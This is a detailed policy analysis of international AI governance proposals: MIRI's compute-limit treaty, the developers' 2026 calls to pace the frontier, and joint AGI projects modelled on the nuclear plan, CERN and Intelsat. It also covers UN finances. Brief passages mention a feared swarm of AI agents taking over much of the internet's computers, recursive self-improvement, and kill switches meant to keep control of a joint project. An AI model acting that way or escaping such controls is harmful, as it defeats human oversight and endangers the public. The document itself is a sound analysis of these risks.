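The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. It acknowledges that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but includes them because better algorithms would weaken the limits on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after four years a training run equivalent to the banned one would need only 1/81 as much, and sixteen chips could finish it in about three weeks. A single breakthrough could undermine the limits even faster. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer,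 the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Checking compliance would mean interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could change the limits. Other powerful states might join the council later, and any country could join the treaty. The authors estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain a couple of years. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt a project, so the threat of sabotage would remain but under agreed rules.

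The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and governments had dealt with misuse and concentration of power. The paper accepts that the political will for this does not exist. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, much as past arms-control agreements did, so the first steps would look much like the Nordic call.

| Function | Guterres's framework | Nordic call | Convention with protocols | Agency like the IAEA | MIRI's draft |
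|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Comparable national assessments | Expertise for every region | Scientific reviews, if parties copy the ozone treaty | Technical staff of its own | Technical body, with limits set in advance of proof |
| Negotiating | Talks within a year | Meetings when models cross thresholds | Regular conference of the parties | Board and general conference | Council led by the US and China |
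| Testing models | Common methods | Before every deployment | Possible protocol | Audits, in OpenAI's version | Mostly replaced by compute limits |
| Handling incidents | Shared lessons | Shared reports | Possible first protocol | Possible extra task | Not a main aim |
| Verifying agreements | Oversight, still undefined | Institution to "enable" it | Only under a protocol | Main task | Main task, with help from national intelligence |
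| Taking binding decisions | None | None | On states that ratify a protocol | Finds breaches and refers them to the Security Council | Bans, sanctions and, at worst, disruption |
| Paying and building capacity | Support for every country | Access to expertise, no money named | Possible fund | Technical assistance | Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

A halt is the strongest proposal, but it would do the least to address incidents, which need attention first. A government could support a modest incident protocol now and favour a halt later, because neither depends on the other.

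### What the developers asked for in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan set out in detail how the new regime would override other rules, but was much vaguer about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on American aviation regulation.

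Employees made the next appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. More than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should build the ability to slow it through international coordination. They did not specify when anyone should use that ability. As amodo explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, building it mostly means developing technology that lets each country check what the other is doing.

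Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, took the letter seriously but accepted only part of it. They found good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but weaker evidence about how far this will speed up progress or cause severe harm. They suggest that governments, if they need to act, set thresholds for dangerous automation and then push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. They remain unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

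Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. Writing of the Hugging Face breach, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
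2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cited the American-Soviet limits on missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could be used to count missile launchers but cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and this objection is hard to answer. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

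Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Developers therefore now support outside scrutiny and perhaps a slower pace, but Amodei, the most outspoken of them, rejects the halt that MIRI wants.

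### The bargain behind the IAEA, and what AI could offer

Few countries would have admitted nuclear inspectors without getting something in return. In the 1950s many governments wanted reactors, fuel and training, and suppliers offered these on condition that whatever they supplied was open to inspection. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty widened this exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

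The bargain had two weaknesses that matter for AI. The five powers did not have to accept the same inspections, and India refused to sign a treaty it considered discriminatory. Shared technology could also help a country build weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Under an AI version of the offer, most countries could receive access to frontier models, computing power and help with testing in return for agreeing not to host unlicensed training. In one respect this is safer than supplying reactors, because a developer can let a country use a model over the internet without handing over its weights. But the developer can also withdraw that access. Mottley said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which Barbados could not do if it depended on a developer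 in California for access.

The nuclear comparison fails for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. IAEA inspectors mainly examine states that wanted nuclear technology from others, whereas AI inspectors would mainly examine states that already have the technology they are inspecting. The United States and China can mainly offer each other verified restraint, which is valuable only to a government that fears the other's AI, or its own, more than it fears losing the race. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead.

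China has another reason to refuse. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with Beijing while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto), saw his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual one.

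Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute built a mathematical model of the AI race with four scenarios. In one, the leading country pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the New Indian Express, this scenario ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. If so, American evidence about what went wrong at OpenAI could do more to change Chinese policy than another export rule. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* similarly suggested that the two governments use their dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

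Chips remain the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, but also the most dangerous, because China could break the agreement and use them to advance its AI faster. The United States could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that industry would write the rules. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Established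 companies can afford expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out.

Executives' motives cannot settle whether a rule is good, but one can ask whom the rule would hurt. MIRI's limits would stop the leading AI companies' next models, so it is hard to see how they would favour those companies. A licence that only three companies could afford would deserve more suspicion, as would evaluators whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss.

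A government could also abuse an agency's powers, since the ability to track chips and interview researchers would be useful to a police state. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a group of one to ten people might be the first to control a superintelligence and would then have unmatched power. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it does not show that a halt is safer than milder rules. The IAEA's structure offers a more practical protection, since the inspectors who find a breach do not decide the punishment. MIRI's executive council would separate these roles less, and at first only two governments would sit on it.

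The most serious objection to a long halt is that people would die of diseases AI might have cured. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so suppose, generously, that each year of delay leads to 40 million avoidable deaths. A 10% risk of extinction for eight billion people means an expected loss of 800 million lives. If a halt eliminated that risk, it would be worth up to 20 years of delay. At a risk of 1%, it would be worth only two years, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. This calculation assumes that the halt works and leaves out future generations, and including them would justify a longer halt. But it shows why people who broadly agree about AI's benefits can disagree sharply about a treaty if they estimate the risk differently. MIRI would reduce the harm from delay by allowing existing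 models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Rules can also go out of date while diplomats are still amending them. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add the type of nerve agent involved to its lists. The change took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. At the rates the Panel reports, the length of task that AI agents can handle would grow between 14-fold and 108-fold in that much time. An AI treaty would need a small technical body that could adjust limits within weeks and whose changes the parties could reverse. MIRI's two-member council could act quickly if both governments agreed, but either one might stall it.

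A state may also sign a treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and this case is the usual argument for including them in a treaty. Yet inspectors still need a competent national authority to work with. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that Chinese regulators may lack the independence or incentives to enforce even their own country's laws. It suggests China's civilian nuclear industry as a partial answer. There, IAEA inspectors work alongside two state bodies inside ministries that the Communist Party leads. Neither body is independent, but the arrangement produces technical checks that foreigners can observe. American regulators would have to satisfy Chinese inspectors too, and the first test of an AI treaty might be whether those inspectors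 were allowed into a data centre in Texas.

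## What joint development of AGI would involve

Some proposals would have states build the most advanced AI systems together. Under a treaty with inspectors, rivals would still build AI separately and check on one another. American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear energy in 1946, and their advisers concluded that inspecting national programmes would never be enough.

### The nuclear precedent of 1946

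In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the public administrator David Lilienthal. Their consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe what it would have owned:

- all the raw materials for nuclear fuel and bombs, along with the mines and refineries;
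- every facility with a military use, including the existing American plants;
- large research centres and its own reactors.

Governments could still have run power stations, under licence and inspection. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would have handed over its bombs and factories in stages.

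The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied more on cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, toughened the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted to leave mining and refining to private industry and begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

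Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and that the veto remain. That would have disarmed the United States before any system of control was working. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances.

Stalin had several reasons to refuse. Foreign inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and plants were, which would have helped the Americans bomb them. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end and could have pulled out before giving them up. Soviet officials also expected the United States to control any UN authority in practice. Above all, Stalin had decided to build his own bomb, and historians doubt that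 any plan would have changed his mind.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that fear of a technology can make a radical plan official policy, but that much of the support may be shallow or cynical. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, though it mattered little because the other powers could always respond to a serious breach by threatening war.

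In some ways AI would be harder to put under joint ownership than nuclear technology. States controlled nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. A country also gains little from more warheads once it is sure it can retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial measures like those the IAEA later took. The history supports that view, though it is only one case, from the start of the Cold War.

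### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a gentler model. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of its purpose. Most versions would pool researchers and computing power without stopping anyone else's work. They differ mainly in whether the laboratory would practise open science or concentrate on safety.

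European governments have taken up the open-science version. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted to replicate CERN's success. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* reports that she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that a Commission spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the initiative would normally be for EU countries. That could exclude Switzerland, where CERN is based. In the article's Japanese edition, *EUの「AI版CERN」構想 スイスは蚊帳の外？*, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that the project is more likely to succeed if more countries join.

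On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes it as a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of states that other countries could join. Partners including AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, a German technology company, have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The laboratory will study models of the physical world, new ways of training AI and tools for science. It is due to start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* ("A European AI laboratory is coming. Poland joins the technological charge").

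The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of GPU time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running constantly, or less than 0.1% of the world's frontier AI chips. If they were all H100s and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the example used for verification above, in about eight months. EFAI could do useful research with that, but it could not keep up with the leading companies. The founders have not decided which licences will apply to the laboratory's models and their weights. If the laboratory publishes the weights, as an open-science institution might, other countries will share the gains immediately, but the release cannot be undone.

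A joint laboratory for safety research would have to be more secretive. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 would need to study models whose weights companies guard closely. Its results could also be hazardous, because a method that gives a small, well-understood model the abilities of a larger one might make the largest models more powerful too. The laboratory would have to review its work before publication and decide which member states could see what it didn't publish. Companies would continue developing their own models and could use any safety methods it published.

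Neither version would end the AI race. At the summit where EFAI was launched, President Macron said Europeans could win it and wanted to (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026). Von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The European governments want joint research mainly to catch up.

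### A consortium with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that one international consortium do all of the most advanced AI development and that nobody else be allowed to carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Member governments would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs and would deny advanced chips to countries that refused to comply. Companies could still sell narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

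The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equivalents that researchers could prove safe. It would move on to stronger systems only if that worked. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power, which would let its researchers work without having to race competitors.

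The United States and China could found a joint AGI project with a few other countries, and every state could join. Only vetted researchers would do the most sensitive work, in a facility cut off from the internet. They would see only the parts of the project they needed. They would face prison for leaking secrets and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a neutral site, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They accept that so much secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research.

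Members would share the gains, which proponents expect to begin with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Sharing discoveries should be fairly easy, because giving one to another country costs almost nothing. Proponents also want members to share the much larger profits from automating human work, but give no formula for dividing them.

They give no voting rule either, which is a serious omission for a body with a monopoly on AGI. Its members would have to decide when a model was safe enough to expand or release. The United States and China would probably not accept one vote per country, since other states could then outvote them on the use of technology they had largely supplied. If votes were allocated by contribution, the two would dominate and most other members would have little say.

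The monopoly would also be hard to enforce, because a few hundred chips could reach its limit, which is the same as the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues relied partly on cloud companies' records to enforce it, but several leading developers now own their data centres. They did not address political feasibility, and suggested that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans.

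### How Intelsat divided shares and votes

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that AGI will be mainly a commercial technology. It concludes that a business owned by many countries, as Intelsat was, may be a better model for joint development than a physics laboratory.

The United States led the world in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global network alone. But it wanted allies and developing countries to see the network as a shared achievement, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building one that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other nations. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat, with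 Comsat as its manager. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered the world by 1969.

Members invested money in proportion to their expected use of the system and received votes on the same basis. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Comsat hired outside companies to build the satellites. The voting rules worked like this:

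1. The United States began with 61% of the votes, according to the annex to the 1964 agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, and the Europeans had the other 30.5%.
2. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia could not supply that many, so at least some Europeans had to agree.
3. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Japan and Australia, even if every European objected.
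4. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with the founders giving up votes in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

Forethought puts the original American share slightly lower, at 60.1%, but a 17% reduction would have taken that below half, which conflicts with the United States' guaranteed majority. Members rarely needed these rules because they made most decisions unanimously.

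The Europeans accepted American control because it was temporary. The founders had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, and everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Under it, Comsat began to hand over management to Intelsat itself. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, but it remained small.

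### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to propose a detailed design, but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join as a non-founder.

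The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that stopped training frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

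The balance of power would depend on exactly how the voting rule is worded. All nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely above the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so they would need outside support if even one of them objected. But companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The only check would then be the founders' consent, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out.

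The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, but would own the results. Other developers in member countries could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the consortium's limit, only with the project's permission and under supervision.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. They would protect a stored model better than one in daily use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run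 the model, and the host government could then try to seize them.

| | CERN for AI | Consortium | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Seven European states in EFAI so far | Open to all, with a small group doing the sensitive work | Nine founders, with others able to buy shares |
| Voting | One vote per state, if it copies CERN | No rule proposed | By shares, with a 52% American stake |
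| Model weights | Possibly public in an open laboratory, restricted in a safety laboratory | Kept in an isolated facility | Encrypted and divided among the founders |
| Private developers | Free to continue | Barred from training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Hired by the project, or need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Gains | Research results, with licences still undecided in EFAI | Shared among members, with no formula | Profits by shares, with 10% for cooperating countries |

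### What each country would receive

Forethought would divide half of the 10% equally among cooperating countries and the other half by population. Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and all 193 UN member states qualified.

- Each country would receive about $259 million from the equal half.
- The other half would come to about $6 for every person in the world.
- Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would receive about $900 per person in total, and India just over $6.
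- The American government's 52% would be worth about $1,500 per American, though it would have paid for those shares.

Dividing all of the reserved profit by population would give each person about $12, which seems fairer to people in large, poor countries. Splitting half of it equally among states gives the many small ones a stronger reason to cooperate.

Countries that cooperated could also buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. The members would promise not to use AI to violate another country's sovereignty. But a country could lose these benefits if the members decided it was no longer "in good standing", a major decision that would require American votes. A poor country that came to depend on the payments would have good reason to avoid offending the United States.

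States could share the gains from AGI without developing it jointly. Oxford researchers proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Governments could also buy shares in the leading developers. Either would be simpler than a joint project, but neither would slow a race or give other countries control over how companies used AGI.

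### Whether a joint project would end the race

A joint project with a real monopoly could pause for months to investigate a worrying result without a competitor overtaking it. This is the best argument for a joint project, but it applies only if everyone capable of competing has joined or stopped developing AGI. An Intelsat for AGI would probably begin without China. For the plan to work, China would have to join later, stopping its own frontier training in return for a minority share. Chinese leaders who would reject a treaty that left them permanently in second place would object to this for much the same reason.

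Forethought replies that the project could outspend its rivals, with training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A tenfold jump would also bring AGI about 20 months closer, if the largest runs would otherwise grow about fourfold a year. Forethought would gladly accept an earlier AGI if its developers could slow down at the most dangerous point. This is a reasonable exchange if the project does slow down, but its members would have paid for enormous data centres and might be impatient for a return. The argument would be more convincing if the project had a written rule on when to pause that a simple majority could not change.

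A joint project could also concentrate power. Several governments overseeing AGI are less likely than one to let a leader use it to become a dictator, because each has reason to fear the others. This arrangement protects the members from one another better than it protects everyone else. Forethought concedes that its nine founders would not represent most of the world's people, but thinks a broader group may not be feasible. It also admits that private companies under good regulation might make better decisions than an international bureaucracy and would concentrate power less.

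Intelsat's main compromise, which was to start with an interim agreement and negotiate a permanent one later, may not work for AGI. European governments could wait for a better deal because satellite technology was likely to spread. After AGI, the country with the most control might increase its lead and refuse to renegotiate. The draft treaty allows the permanent agreement to be delayed until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. America's partners would do better to insist on permanent voting rights from the start, while the United States still needs their chips and machines.

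A national project could still overtake a joint one, particularly if the joint project were a European laboratory with a small fraction of the world's chips. A member of the joint project could also run the rival one, as would happen if the United States joined but kept a secret programme. Governments would therefore have to monitor computing outside any project that claimed a monopoly.

No government appears to have endorsed a joint monopoly on AGI in 2025 or 2026. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, promised to "ensure that the most powerful AI systems are built in the US", Mobile World Live reports. An Intelsat for AGI could partly serve that goal, since half of its computing power would be in the US, but the US government would have to give other governments a say over releases.

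Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or build a rival project. Germany and the Netherlands, two of the founders Forethought proposes, are already in EFAI, but EFAI's 11,400 chips give them little leverage. The Netherlands has much more through ASML, if it is willing to use it against the United States.

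## What money, staff and national capacity exist

The new European laboratory will start with €800 million in pledges. Most of the other proposals rely in some way on the UN, which began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The UN has only a small office for AI, and many of its member states have nobody who could act on a warning about an AI incident.

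### The UN's cash crisis

The UN's regular budget pays for its permanent staff and everyday work, while a separate budget covers peacekeeping. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, this largely reflects a proposed 15% cut, but the same article gives a total only $270 million, or about 7%, below the 2025 budget.

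The cuts are part of UN80, a reform programme that Guterres began in 2025, the UN's eightieth year. It merges services such as payroll, moves jobs to cheaper cities and removes posts. The Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts by October 2026 (allAfrica, *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*, 2026). Guterres has asked for $3.3 billion and 11,150 posts for 2027 (Babs-Kufeji, *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget*, 2026).

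Members paying late or not at all is the UN's main financial problem, and smaller budgets do not solve it. The United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%, so about 42% of this income depends on the two governments whose developers an AI agreement would mostly constrain. At the end of April, unpaid dues were about $2.8 billion and the UN had enough cash to last until mid-August (United Nations meeting record, 2026). The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, promised to save the September gathering of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

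In September, the United States paid $725 million and China $641 million towards the regular budget. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that unpaid dues then stood at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. India's delegate complained that a single member owed more than 90% of the arrears. He did not name the member, but the United States is the obvious candidate, since it owes over $4 billion including peacekeeping.

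Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a government that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. The United States is responsible for 27% of the $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–27. Including its share of the regular budget, its dues come to about $2.1 billion a year, so it would lose its vote at roughly $4.3 billion in arrears. That gives Washington a reason to keep paying something, though it would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost its Assembly vote.

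An accounting rule had made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit members with money it had never received. If the Assembly approved $100 for a programme but members paid only $85, and the UN spent all of it, the missing $15 counted as savings. The UN then had to take $15 off its members' next bills, including those of members that had not paid. In June the Assembly's budget committee agreed to stop returning money the UN never collected, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. Without the change, the UN would have had to credit members with $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The new rule is a four-year trial, and Ramanathan said it gives the UN a chance to repair its finances but does not make them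 sound.

In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, about half of them UN bodies, and its departure from WHO took effect the same month. The country is due to leave UNESCO, which lends staff to the Panel's secretariat, at the end of December. The White House credits Trump with saving over $1 billion by shrinking the UN bureaucracy, Hindustan Times reports.

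### The search for a Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December nobody had been chosen to succeed him. The Security Council recommends a candidate, who needs nine votes and no veto, and the General Assembly then appoints them. Council members first hold secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members use red ballots, which shows whether a candidate is likely to be vetoed.

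The tenth poll, on 30 November, produced no winner. WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* gives the results for the leading candidates.

| Candidate | Position | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | Head of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Diplomat and former UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 1 |
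| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | Head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than enough votes but faces two vetoes. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one.

Their records give little indication of what they would do about AI. Grynspan's country, Costa Rica, and Spain led the negotiations that created the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and UNCTAD under Grynspan has written about AI mainly as a question of development and access. Nusseibeh's government signed the Nordic call. Of the four, Grossi knows the most about how an inspectorate works but faces the most opposition.

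The Council has chosen late before, recommending Kurt Waldheim ten days before he took office in 1972. If it doesn't recommend anyone in time, an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker, or the Assembly might extend Guterres's term, as it did for Trygve Lie in 1950 after a Soviet veto. A caretaker would have little authority to press governments for the risk-management framework that Guterres wants by November 2027. Even a prompt choice could cause delay, because new Secretaries-General usually pick their own senior officials and could replace the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

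### The UN offices that work on AI

Gill heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of an envoy's office that depended on donations. Between January 2021 and November 2024 the earlier office received $5.3 million, or about $1.4 million a year. The European Union gave 34% and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave 28%. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is listed as a donor. In late 2024 the office had eleven positions, of which two were vacant and three were for junior officers, who are normally paid by their home governments.

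Guterres then asked the Assembly to put the new office on the regular budget, with 16 posts, at a cost of $2.7 million in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026. Six of the posts would replace donor-funded positions, and ten would be new. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) reports that the Assembly's budget advisers supported the six and opposed the ten. They first wanted a clearer picture of existing work, to avoid duplication. This was a fair concern, since a survey of more than 40 UN bodies had already drawn over 500 submissions about their digital activities. The Assembly often follows these advisers, so the office probably began with closer to six permanent posts than 16. At the average cost per post in the request, six would cost about $1.2 million a year.

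Moving from donations to the UN's regular budget makes the office less dependent on a few donors, but exposes it to shortfalls when the largest member states fall behind on their dues.

The Panel's support is even less secure. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the Assembly's request that the Secretary-General provide it "within existing resources and mandates". The ITU, UNESCO and other agencies lend staff to the Panel and could recall them when their own budgets run short.

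The table compares these resources with those of an inspectorate (the IAEA), Britain's national testing institute and the AI industry. The figure for companies is a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. The IAEA and British budgets are approximate.

| Organisation | Money in a year | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion in 2026 | 11,150 posts proposed for 2027 | Member states |
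| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | $3.4 million requested for 2026 | 16 posts requested, of which advisers supported six | Regular budget and donors |
| The Panel's secretariat | No new money in its founding resolution | Staff from Gill's office, the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies | The bodies that lend them |
| IAEA | A little over €400 million in its regular budget | About 280 inspectors in 2021 | Member states, with the US paying about a quarter |
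| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | British government |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion of planned capital spending in 2026 | Not comparable | The companies and their lenders |

The four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, so the UN's regular budget would cover less than two days of their spending. This comparison does not measure how much an overseer needs. Most of the companies' money buys chips and buildings, and an AI regulator does not need to match that spending, just as an aviation authority does not need its own airliners.

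Assessing evidence costs little. The IPCC's authors work unpaid, and its own budget is under 10 million Swiss francs in most years. A few million dollars and a dozen secure posts would probably give the AI Panel the fact-checkers and translators that its first report needed, but not access to developers' unpublished results, which is its larger problem.

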